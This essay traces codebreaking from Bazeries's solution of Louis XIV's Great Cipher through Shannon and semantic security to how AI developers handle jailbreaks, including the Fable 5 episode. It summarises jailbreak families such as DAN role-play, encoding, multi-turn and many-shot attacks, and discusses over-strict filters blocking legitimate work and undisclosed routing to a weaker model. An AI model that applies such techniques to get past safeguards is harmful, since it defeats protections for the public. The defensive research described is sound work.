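Louis XIV's Great Cipher, devised by Antoine Rossignol and his son Bonaventure, had less than half as many numbers as the cipher Scovell solved, yet nobody is known to have read it until 1891. That year Gendron, a French staff officer studying the campaigns of Louis's general Catinat, came across dispatches written in numbers. Several cryptologists had already failed to read them. Gendron took them to Étienne Bazeries, another army officer, who explained his solution in Burgaud and Bazeries (1893), *Le Masque de fer*.

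Bazeries noticed that the same sequences of numbers kept recurring and that there were no more than about 600 different numbers. Six hundred words are too few to write French, so most of the numbers had to stand for syllables. He then counted all 11,125 groups in seven dispatches. Each number appeared about 19 times on average, but the number 22 appeared 187 times and 124 appeared 185 times.

Next he guessed a phrase. Military letters were likely to mention "les ennemis" (the enemies) often, and if the clerk had split it into syllables it would take five groups. Bazeries looked for a recurring sequence of five and found these:

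| les | en | ne | mi | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 | 22 | 146 | 46 | 469 |
| 124 | 22 | 125 | 46 | 574 |
| 124 | 22 | 125 | 46 | 120 |
| 124 | 22 | 125 | 46 | 584 |
| 124 | 22 | 125 | 46 | 345 |

Homophones were only a partial defence, as the columns show. The table had many numbers for S, but they appeared in the same position each time a stock phrase was repeated, so one correct guess identified five at once. The Rossignols had also given "en" and "les" only one number each, although both were extremely common.

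The phrase accounted for just under a tenth of the text. Another sequence now read "? les en ? ? mi ?", which Bazeries completed as "que les ennemis", with the N and the E enciphered separately. That gave him four more numbers and brought the total to about 12%. The work then became steadily easier, and he could use the sense of a sentence to identify numbers that appeared only two or three times, such as 358 for "argent" (money).

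Bazeries later found good evidence that he was right. The French war archives held a plain copy of one of the dispatches, dated 19 August 1691, and he says he learned of it only long after his first solution. His reading of 330 has weaker support. A disgraced general was to walk the ramparts of his prison "with a 330". Bazeries read this as "masque" (mask), considered the reading certain, and announced that he had identified the Man in the Iron Mask. But 330 appears only once in the seven dispatches, so there is nothing to check the reading against, and "mask" would be a strange word to include in such a small table.

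The Great Cipher survived so long partly because it was well designed. It was a two-part table with plenty of homophones and nulls, and one number, 27, cancelled the group before it. Clerks could write a word with its own number or split it into syllables. Louis's ministers also handled the tables carefully, replacing them about every three years and keeping a spare. In one letter, Louvois, the minister of war, told a commander to leave the new cipher sealed unless the enemy attacked his town, never to carry it on his person, and to be ready to return it at the end of the campaign.

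The cipher went unsolved for two centuries, but it wasn't under attack for all that time. Once the wars were over, few people had any reason to read the letters, and Bazeries says that experts regarded ciphers of this type as absolutely indecipherable, which probably discouraged attempts. The material he needed had been in the archives all along. Replacing tables protects future letters only if the owner replaces them faster than a codebreaker can solve them. The three-year replacement schedule wouldn't have saved the French in Spain, because Scovell needed less than a year.

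Bazeries did think size mattered. He wrote that a table of 587 groups was not an insurmountable difficulty, but that trying to reconstruct one of 5,000 or 6,000 would be hopeless without knowing a good deal about the subjects of the letters. Scovell's experience partly supports him. The 1,400-number table took him far longer than the 150-number one, and he broke it because he could constantly tell from words left in plaintext what the French were writing about.

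### How much a longer table buys

Shannon's unicity distance gives a rough measure of how much security the extra entries add. Suppose a codebreaker knows the word list of a two-part table with N entries but not which number goes with which entry. There are N! possible keys (1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to N), one for each way of matching the numbers to the entries. Shannon measured this uncertainty in bits, as log2(N!), where each bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities.

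Intercepted text reduces the uncertainty because most wrong keys turn it into nonsense. How quickly this happens depends on the redundancy of the text, meaning the part that a reader could have predicted anyway. If each code group carries 3 bits of redundancy, each new group eliminates about seven out of every eight wrong keys that remain. The wrong keys run out at about this length:

unicity distance = log2(N!) ÷ redundancy per group

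The key for an ordinary cipher alphabet of 26 letters has 88 bits, and English has about 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter. Dividing 88 by 3.2 gives the 28 letters mentioned earlier. The table below applies the formula to nomenclators. The 3 bits per group is an assumption, since the true value depends on the word list and how the clerk uses it.

| Entries | Example | Key in bits | Groups of text before one key fits |
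|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Army of Portugal Code | 870 | 290 |
| 587 | Louis XIV's Great Cipher | 4,560 | 1,520 |
| 1,000 | | 8,530 | 2,840 |
| 1,400 | Great Paris Cipher | 12,620 | 4,210 |
| 2,000 | | 19,050 | 6,350 |

Doubling a table from 1,000 to 2,000 entries raises the amount of traffic needed for a unique solution from about 2,840 groups to 6,350, or 2.2 times as much. Once traffic passes that limit, the owner has to double the table again. Bazeries had more than seven times the theoretical minimum traffic for a table of 587 entries, so in principle the solution had been unique since the dispatches were written.

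The gain can also be smaller than this. A table with 2,000 numbers could carry one more bit per group than a table with 1,000, but only if the clerk uses it fully. If the added entries are rare words, the clerk's letters will look much as they did before, and the unused bit counts as redundancy. With 4 bits of redundancy per group, the limit is about 4,760 groups, only 1.7 times that of the smaller table. Homophones avoid this problem if clerks use them evenly, but the instructions to clerks suggest that this was hard to achieve.

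Numbering the entries in alphabetical order is much more damaging. In a one-part table with 1,000 entries spread over 1,200 numbers, 200 numbers are left blank. A codebreaker who knows the word list only has to work out which ones, and that takes about 775 bits of information instead of 8,530. At the same redundancy, about 260 groups would be enough. Scrambling the numbers therefore improves security far more than doubling how many there are.

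The formula can predict the fall of a real table too early or too late. It gives the point at which only one solution fits but doesn't account for the labour of finding it, which is why the Great Cipher could remain unread long after its solution had become unique. It also assumes that the codebreaker has only enciphered text. A plain word beside a number, or two versions of the same dispatch, can reveal an entry outright, and a captured table makes the calculation irrelevant.

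The formula also counts a table as either solved or unsolved. An entry that never appears in the letters stays unknown however much text the codebreaker collects. Wellington could still act on a dispatch while Scovell had hundreds of numbers left to solve. A table's owner cares about when the enemy learns something useful, which usually happens well before the last entry is solved.

### What a large table cost its owners

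Every added entry had to go into every copy of the table. France had six armies in Spain in 1812, and their commanders needed to write to one another as well as to Paris. Each copy travelled through country where guerrillas attacked couriers, and anyone who captured one could read everyone's letters. When Joseph lost his copy at Vitoria, the table no longer gave any protection against the people who captured it, despite the years of work that had gone into compiling it.

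A large table didn't guarantee that a clerk could find the word he wanted. In the letter Hansky studied, the clerk wrote "direct-ant" for "dirigeant" (heading), perhaps because he couldn't find suitable syllables among the table's 1,400 entries. Someone at the receiving end glued a strip with the decoded words onto the letter. The same passages also appear in the margin, encoded with a second table, possibly because the recipient meant to forward them to his division commanders. Anyone who captured the sheet, which Hansky compares to the Rosetta Stone, would have had plain text matched with entries from two tables.

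Some users didn't want a new table. Cryptiana describes the case of Alexander von Greiffenklau, who represented the Holy Roman Emperor in Constantinople in the 1640s. When Vienna wanted to update his cipher in 1646, he replied that the change would cause "irreparable confusion and hindrance", because he and his copyist had no time to work with an unfamiliar one. He enciphered only small parts of his reports, and in at least one he used the numbers for single letters and ignored those for whole words, so adding more words to the table would not have made that report more secure.

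These problems all arise because the list is the key. A chancery had to replace the whole list to change the key, and anyone who saw the list had the key. Klaus Pommerening's notes for the University of Mainz describe a partial remedy called superencryption, in which the clerk enciphers the code numbers a second time. He might do this by adding digits from a separate random table without carrying. If MILAN is 417 and the next random digits are 258, he adds column by column (4 + 2, 1 + 5, 7 + 8), drops the 1 from 15, and sends 665.

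The idea dates back at least to the 15th-century architect Leon Battista Alberti, but it became standard only much later. Pommerening doesn't think it makes the codebreaker's task much harder. It mainly offers some protection if the enemy captures the codebook. It also let the owner change part of the secret, the random digits, often while keeping the same expensive codebook.

### The telegraph and Kerckhoffs's principle

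The telegraph made it much harder to keep relying on one table, because every telegram passed through the hands of whoever ran the line, while a courier's letter was exposed only if someone stopped the courier. *Seward's Other Folly*, an article on the first American cipher telegrams, describes how John Bigelow, the US minister in Paris in the 1860s, warned Secretary of State William Seward that the French authorities would be the first to read any telegram sent to the legation. Bigelow wanted a new cipher for the State Department and suggested a different one for each legation.

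The unicity calculation shows why the volume of traffic mattered. A table with 2,000 entries reaches its limit once an enemy has intercepted 6,350 code groups. An enemy who captures 50 groups a day from couriers reaches that number in about four months, while one who copies 1,000 a day from a telegraph line needs less than a week. A chancery can't design, copy and deliver a new table of that size every week.

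Armies also had to teach secret codes to field officers once they began using the telegraph extensively. *A French cipher from the late 19th century* (Géraud-Stewart and Naccache, 2020) describes the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–1871 as the first major European conflict in which this happened. The more officers an army trained, the more likely it was that one would desert and reveal the codes, and almost every code known at the time failed if the enemy knew how it worked.

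Auguste Kerckhoffs addressed this problem in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). He argued that a military cipher must remain secure even if the system falls into enemy hands. Only the key should be secret, and it should be easy to memorize and change. A nomenclator fails this test however long it is. According to Géraud-Stewart and Naccache, the French army later developed codes that were simple enough to teach to soldiers and meant to resist an enemy who knew the method.

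The change was slow. Pommerening notes that a codebook combined with superencryption was still the most widely used cryptographic method in the First World War. But designers increasingly worked on methods that turned a key and a message into ciphertext, first by hand, then with machines and finally with computers. After a theft, they could issue a new key and keep the method.

These keyed algorithms also show that nomenclators had enough possible keys. A table with 1,000 scrambled entries has an 8,530-bit key, while many modern ciphers use 128-bit keys. The table is still far weaker, because a codebreaker can solve it one entry at a time. Bazeries knew he was making progress when a tenth of the text made sense, and each syllable he solved helped him find the next. Designers of modern ciphers try to prevent this kind of partial success, so that a key with one wrong bit produces gibberish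 and gives no sign that it is nearly right.

### From longer keys to definitions of security

Claude Shannon, then at Bell Laboratories, analyzed secrecy mathematically in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He defined perfect secrecy as the case in which the enemy learns nothing new about a message from its cipher text. If Milan and Venice seemed equally likely targets before the enemy saw the cipher text, they must seem equally likely afterwards. Shannon proved that this requires at least as much key as there is information in all the messages sent with it. The one-time pad meets this condition by using a random key as long as the message and never reusing it. A table of fixed size doesn't meet it, because its key stays the same while the letters accumulate, so the table would have to grow as fast as the correspondence.

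Perfect secrecy is impractical for most purposes, so most modern systems offer something weaker. Shannon distinguished between what an enemy could work out in theory and what they could work out with a realistic amount of effort. A cipher with a 128-bit key is insecure by the first standard. If the message is ordinary English stored at 8 bits per letter, only one key fits after about 20 letters. The cipher's security depends entirely on how hard that key is to find.

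Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined this kind of security precisely in *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984). Under their definition, called semantic security, seeing the ciphertext gives an attacker with realistic computing power almost no help in learning anything about the message. An equivalent definition takes the form of a game. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length and receives the encryption of one, picked at random. The system is secure if no realistic attacker can guess which message was encrypted noticeably more than half the time.

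An attacker can win this game immediately against the toy nomenclator from the beginning by submitting "Milan Milan" and "Milan Venice". An answer of 72 72 means the first message was encrypted, and 72 35 means the second was. The designer could give Milan ten different numbers, but then the attacker could submit one message that repeats "Milan" eleven times and another made of eleven different words. The first message would have to use at least one number twice. A long enough message defeats a table of any size, so the definition rules out every fixed table without a Scovell or a Bazeries having to break each one.

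Goldwasser and Micali also built a system and proved that it meets the definition if a certain problem in number theory is hard. The problem is telling whether a number is a perfect square modulo the product of two large unknown primes when the easy tests give no answer. Anyone who could win the game against their system could use the same method to solve it. The proof therefore covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and the designer doesn't need a list of known ones. It doesn't cover a stolen key or a careless user, and its guarantee fails if someone finds a fast way to solve the problem.

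Modern designs still turn out to have weaknesses. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message, and was designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* in July 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. This took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

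Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so halving the number of bits reduces the attacker's work by far more than half. If a system should take 2^128 steps to break and an attack reduces this to 2^64, the work shrinks by a factor of about 18 billion billion. The signature scheme HAWK had a stated target of this kind, so everyone could see that the scheme had missed it. Philip II had no such target for judging his General Cipher, and developers can't easily judge a filter that refuses harmful requests this way. PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026 that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the attack appeared. Nobody had deployed it yet, so no signatures in use were at risk.

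## What do developers do after a jailbreak is found, and what does the fix cost?

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began sharing a role-play prompt called DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which asked the model to act as though its rules didn't apply. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes DAN as a universal jailbreak, meaning that it worked on almost any forbidden question, whether about hacking, weapons or sex.

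A blocklist entry for DAN would have stopped people who copied the prompt word for word, but anyone could invent another character. Over the next few years, developers trained models to resist such prompts and added classifiers that check the request, the answer or the model's internal activity, so an attacker had to get past several systems instead of one. They also attacked their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, and let British and American government institutes test models before release.

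These changes made fixing jailbreaks a routine process. Someone reports a jailbreak or the developer detects it, and staff judge how serious it is. If necessary, they rewrite the rules for what the filter should block. They then generate training examples, retrain the classifier, choose a threshold and release the result.

### Finding out about a jailbreak

Philip II kept using a broken cipher because nobody told him it was broken. Many people who break AI developers' filters want to tell them, but most developers make this difficult. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper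 emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes that pay for reports of jailbreaks involving biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Company staff then grade the report against criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from revealing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them.

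Barton-Cooper and Gleave find and report jailbreaks themselves, so they have an interest in better terms, but the programme rules they quote support their complaint. The agreements have a good purpose, since publishing a jailbreak before the fix would help attackers. But they also prevent outsiders from knowing how many jailbreaks a developer receives or how long it takes to fix them, so it is hard to check any claim that breaks are becoming rarer.

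One proposal would create an independent clearinghouse to grade reports by a common standard, alert every affected developer at once and publish the counts. Ordinary software has had such a body, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

Developers also look for misuse in their own traffic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic prompts its model Claude to assess the conversation after each response. The assessment records any harm involved, whether Claude refused, and the conversation's priority for human review. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

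Even a 1% false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose that one in every thousand conversations is harmful (an invented figure) and that Claude assesses a million of them. It would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and about 9,990 of the harmless ones, or roughly 13 false alarms for each harmful conversation it caught. This may be acceptable if a flag only queues a conversation for review, but would be much harder to defend if every flag blocked a user. The 78% also depends on the stronger classifier being right, because harmful conversations that both systems missed aren't counted as misses.

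### Rewriting the rules and retraining

Anthropic described the middle steps of this process when it updated Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from forbidden content, to spell out the harmless uses. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the draft. Staff then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally blocked harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm.

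That update was meant to block less. Developers also need examples of attacks to train a classifier against jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, staff trained its cybersecurity classifiers by collecting forbidden exchanges and altering them to resemble the kinds of jailbreak that worried them most. Over repeated rounds, they had automated attackers generate more attacks and added these to the training data. They gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out by itself, because such tasks make large-scale abuse possible.

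The finished filter works in two stages. A small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes on anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then checks those conversations, and the filter combines the outputs of both to determine what to block. The probe takes little compute, and the slower language model has to process only the fraction of traffic that the probe passes on.

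Anthropic also has to choose the classifier score at which it starts blocking requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company blocks anyway. Suppose dangerous requests normally score 0.8 or more. If the threshold is 0.8, an attacker can get an answer by rewording a dangerous request so that its score drops from 0.82 to 0.78. If a safety margin lowers the threshold to 0.5, the rewording has to bring the score below 0.5.

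A margin also makes many jailbreaks less useful. Someone who lowers a request's score from 0.55 to 0.45 gets past the filter, but the answer is probably harmless anyway. The drawback is that the filter refuses honest users whenever one of their requests scores between 0.5 and 0.8.

How much a block hurts users also depends on what happens next. Instead of simply refusing, Fable 5 passes the request to a less capable Anthropic model, at first always Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The weaker model may answer easy questions just as well, so blocks mainly hurt people with difficult but legitimate work.

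### The Claude Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. That day it also gave a small group of vetted cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards. It also chose a much larger safety margin than for any earlier model.

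Anthropic said at the launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and that it had accepted this to release the model quickly. Its pre-launch bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards one.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reported that cybersecurity experts had warned the safeguards might not be sufficient. Other security researchers found them far too strict. They complained that simple tasks such as analysing code regularly set off keyword filters, according to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. An account of one tester's first experiences on longform.social suggested that the classifiers might be reacting to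 the subject of cybersecurity in general, without distinguishing harmless work from attacks.

The filters were trained classifiers, but a programmer whose harmless question is blocked can't easily tell a classifier from a keyword list. A classifier with a wide safety margin can make the same mistake the bank's blocklist made with the translation question.

Some of the safeguards were also invisible to users at first, and Anthropic soon apologised for this. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said it could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic decided that users were entitled to know what was being blocked and why, but warned that making the safeguards visible would temporarily increase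 false positives. A safeguard that works only while nobody knows about it fails Kerckhoffs's test for a military cipher.

Within days of the launch, US officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards. CNAS says researchers at several other companies had also done so and had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". When Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and withdraw the model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

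The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic at first called it potentially narrow and said the government had given it only verbal evidence. After reviewing the report, Anthropic said the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The company then tested other models on the same problems. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

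If Anthropic's comparison is right, the researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't have obtained elsewhere, which is a strong argument against treating the incident as an emergency. But Anthropic ran the tests itself while its most important product was offline, and the comparison covers only what the researchers extracted. Officials had reason to worry about what else the same technique might produce from a model that, without its safeguards, was better at attacking software than almost any human expert.

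Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a fix and trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in the report. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic said the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

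The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report. Anthropic also said that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it didn't say how much more often, so readers of the announcement couldn't tell how much the patch disrupted honest programmers' work.

Some users thought the model had become less intelligent after its return. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog, reports that an outside benchmarking group found the reason within a day. The model was the same, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The post says this happened quietly, although Anthropic had promised to notify users of every block.

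The episode also changed how outsiders could report jailbreaks. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where anyone could submit a cybersecurity jailbreak for Fable 5. The programme doesn't pay, but researchers don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They can tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic kept its restrictive terms for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons, and attribute the difference to outside pressure, not the size of the risk.

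### How serious is a jailbreak?

After the redeployment, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers were meant to block, along with a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. The list has four categories. "Prohibited use", such as writing ransomware, helps attackers far more than defenders. "High-risk dual use" includes testing a company's defences by breaking into them, which security professionals do every day and criminals also do. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block everything in these two categories.

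"Low-risk dual use" mostly helps defenders. It includes finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find, and the classifiers blocked a large fraction of it as part of the safety margin. "Benign use" covers ordinary work such as debugging and installing security updates, where any block is a mistake. Because most of the margin lies in these last two categories, a person can jailbreak Fable 5 without obtaining anything that Anthropic considers dangerous.

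The draft scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can already do the same | It produces expert-level work with severe consequences |
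| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many attempts | One or two attempts |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Months of specialist work | Already public |

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers may raise it, for instance if no quick fix exists or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is always CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

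Under this rule, a jailbreak can become less serious even if nobody fixes it. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0. A developer might therefore report fewer serious jailbreaks each year partly because freely available tools have improved. This way of counting is fair if the claim is that breaks are no longer worth the attacker's effort, but it doesn't show that the filter has become harder to break.

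If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, that jailbreak would score at or near zero for capability gain. Readers have some reason to be suspicious, because the company drafted the scale just after a dispute in which its main defence was that the jailbreak added little or no capability. But CNAS had suggested a similar scale on 26 June. It also has four axes and gives a low rating to capabilities already available elsewhere. It adds a measure of whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange, in a longer conversation, or throughout a long task that the model carries out by itself.

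The bigger disagreement is about who should rate jailbreaks. CNAS wants government agencies to receive reports, reproduce the attacks on models from different companies and decide how serious they are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who welcome Anthropic's scale, point out that developers like to advertise how well their models resist attack, which gives them a reason to rate jailbreaks too low.

### What the fixes cost honest users

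Anthropic spent the months after the redeployment trying to block fewer harmless requests. The figures below all come from the company. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the September figure, and Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported the November figures.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on users |
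|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch of Fable 5 | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier | More blocks on harmless coding, no figure given |
| 7 August | New biology rules and classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

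If users had hit 100 biology fallbacks at launch and kept asking the same questions, the August update would have cut that number to 15. Fable 5.1 kept the same biology safeguards, and Fable 5.2 would have cut the number to 9. Axios's September report also gives an 85% reduction for biology, but this is probably the August improvement, so it shouldn't be counted twice.

The remaining blocks affect some users more than others. The August update mainly helped students, doctors, and people with everyday questions about symptoms or lab results. Anthropic still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model and acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

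The launch figure of under 5% of sessions is a poor guide to how often the filter interrupts any particular group. If 2% of all sessions were about biology and the filter interrupted every one of them, the overall figure could still be under 5%. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the 5% includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption to honest users. It is also not a false positive rate, because it is a share of all sessions rather than of harmless requests.

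Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its classifiers on harmless questions about sensitive subjects. According to the system card, the model refused 0% of them without any special instructions and 0.34% with the instructions used on the company's website. These rates therefore don't include harmless questions that a classifier would send elsewhere.

A more relevant test used real conversations about cybersecurity from two older Anthropic models. A language model picked out the purely defensive ones, and Anthropic checked how many of these each newer model's classifiers would block. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than those of Opus 5, a less capable model with looser safeguards. The test compares the classifiers on the same requests, but it relies on a language model to judge which requests were harmless.

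The number of blocks can also fall for several reasons. The classifier may have become more accurate, the rules may have become looser, or more harmful requests may be getting through. The first two both happened with Fable 5.1. Its classifiers raised fewer false alarms on work such as secure coding and responding to attacks, and Anthropic also began to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. It continued to block the same search in compiled programs, where the human-readable code is missing and attackers are more often at work.

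The third possibility seems less likely. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially all of a set of harmful cybersecurity requests, and the model was about as robust as Fable 5 against an automated attacker. Anthropic says the same about Fable 5.2 compared with Fable 5.1.

In June, Amazon's researchers alarmed the government by getting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Less than three months later, Anthropic changed its rules to let anyone with the source code ask for much the same thing. When the security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1, its automated attacker got the model to identify known vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic didn't count this as a jailbreak because its policy now permitted it.

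Outsiders have measured less of the safeguards' effect on ordinary work, but there is some evidence beyond Anthropic's counts of blocks. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a gap between their scores on ordinary tasks shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. Paddo reports a gap of 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, which tests work done by typing commands to a computer, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The scores are Anthropic's own, but they measure lost work more directly than a count of interruptions does. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards' interventions.

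### Checking the user as well as the request

Some false positives would remain even if a classifier interpreted every request correctly. A security tester hired to break into a network and a criminal trying to do the same may send identical requests. Anthropic says the two differ in who is doing the work and with whose permission. A filter that receives only the text can't block the criminal without also blocking the tester.

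Developers are therefore starting to vary safeguards by user. Fable 5.2 still blocks work such as penetration testing and most biology research. It sends cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations that need to do this work to apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. This can remove false positives without retraining the classifier, but only for applicants who are approved. Independent researchers and small companies may find approval harder to get than a large firm would. An attacker who steals a verified account also faces fewer safeguards.

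OpenAI has restricted access as well. On 1 September, the day Anthropic began to let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, OpenAI announced that its forthcoming model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its own framework. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fable 5.1 sucht Lücken, Astra wird eingehegt*, writes that the two companies drew opposite conclusions from the same ability, since OpenAI narrowed access to it. In December the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards off and said the results supported the rating. Because the safeguards were off, the test could not measure how often they block harmless work.

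### Why a convergence claim needs a false positive rate

Nobody can jailbreak a filter that refuses everything. If the bank in the earlier example lowered its threshold to 0.1, its classifier would block all four requests. Breaks would stop, but customers would have no reason to use the chatbot. Fable 5's biology filter came fairly close to refusing everything at launch.

Few developers would go that far on purpose, but they could drift in that direction one patch at a time. Suppose two developers each start with 20 known jailbreaks and a filter that blocks 1% of harmless requests. After five rounds of patching, the first has one jailbreak left but blocks 30% of harmless requests, while the second has five left and still blocks 1%. The first filter looks closer to convergence by jailbreak count, but its developer may only have made it stricter each round. The second developer has improved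 the filter's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Anyone who claims that patching is converging should therefore report a false positive rate and the harmless requests used to measure it. A filter that rarely interrupts questions about cooking may still block half of a security team's work. The rules also have to stay the same while someone counts the jailbreaks, or the count has to allow for the changes. Otherwise the count could fall because the developer now permits requests that used to require a jailbreak. Anthropic made such a change in September for searches of source code, though it may have had good reasons.

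## Does a fix stop attacks other than the one that prompted it?

Anthropic's 99% figure for its new Fable 5 classifier covered only the reported technique. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had already tested how far a fix carries over to other attacks. They updated several kinds of filter using a few examples of a jailbreak, then tested each filter on new attacks, some of the same kind and some altered. One filter was a list of patterns and another was a trained classifier, so the experiment compares the two directly.

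Other groups had publicly broken strong new defences within hours of their release. The researchers studied how much a developer could gain by reacting quickly, instead of looking for a filter that could withstand every attack.

### How the experiment worked

The benchmark, RapidResponseBench, contains six families of attack. In one, a second AI model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it gets an answer. The others hide the request inside a different task, ask for a warning instead of a refusal, fill the prompt with examples of a model misbehaving, approach the forbidden subject over several turns, or encode the request. Each family has two versions. The researchers gave the filters examples of the first and kept the second, a variant, for testing. In the last family, the first version turns the request into numbers or shifted letters, and the variant uses Morse code.

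The researchers used one set of 100 harmful requests to produce examples, another to test the first version of each attack, and a third to test the variants. No request was in more than one set, so a filter couldn't succeed by memorising requests. The targets were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, each behind Llama Guard 2, Meta's classifier for harmful requests. To estimate how often honest users would be refused, the researchers counted refusals on WildChat, a collection of real requests to ChatGPT.

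A handful of examples is very little to train on, so the researchers used another language model to write more. This model summarised the strategy behind an observed jailbreak and applied it to other harmful requests, up to 1,000 times per jailbreak family. Five defences then used the observed and generated examples in different ways.

| Defence | Response to a new jailbreak | Protection lost on unseen variants |
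|---|---|---|
| Pattern list | A language model writes a text pattern for each example, and any match blocks a request | Large |
| Retrained classifier | The researchers train Llama Guard on the examples | Much smaller |
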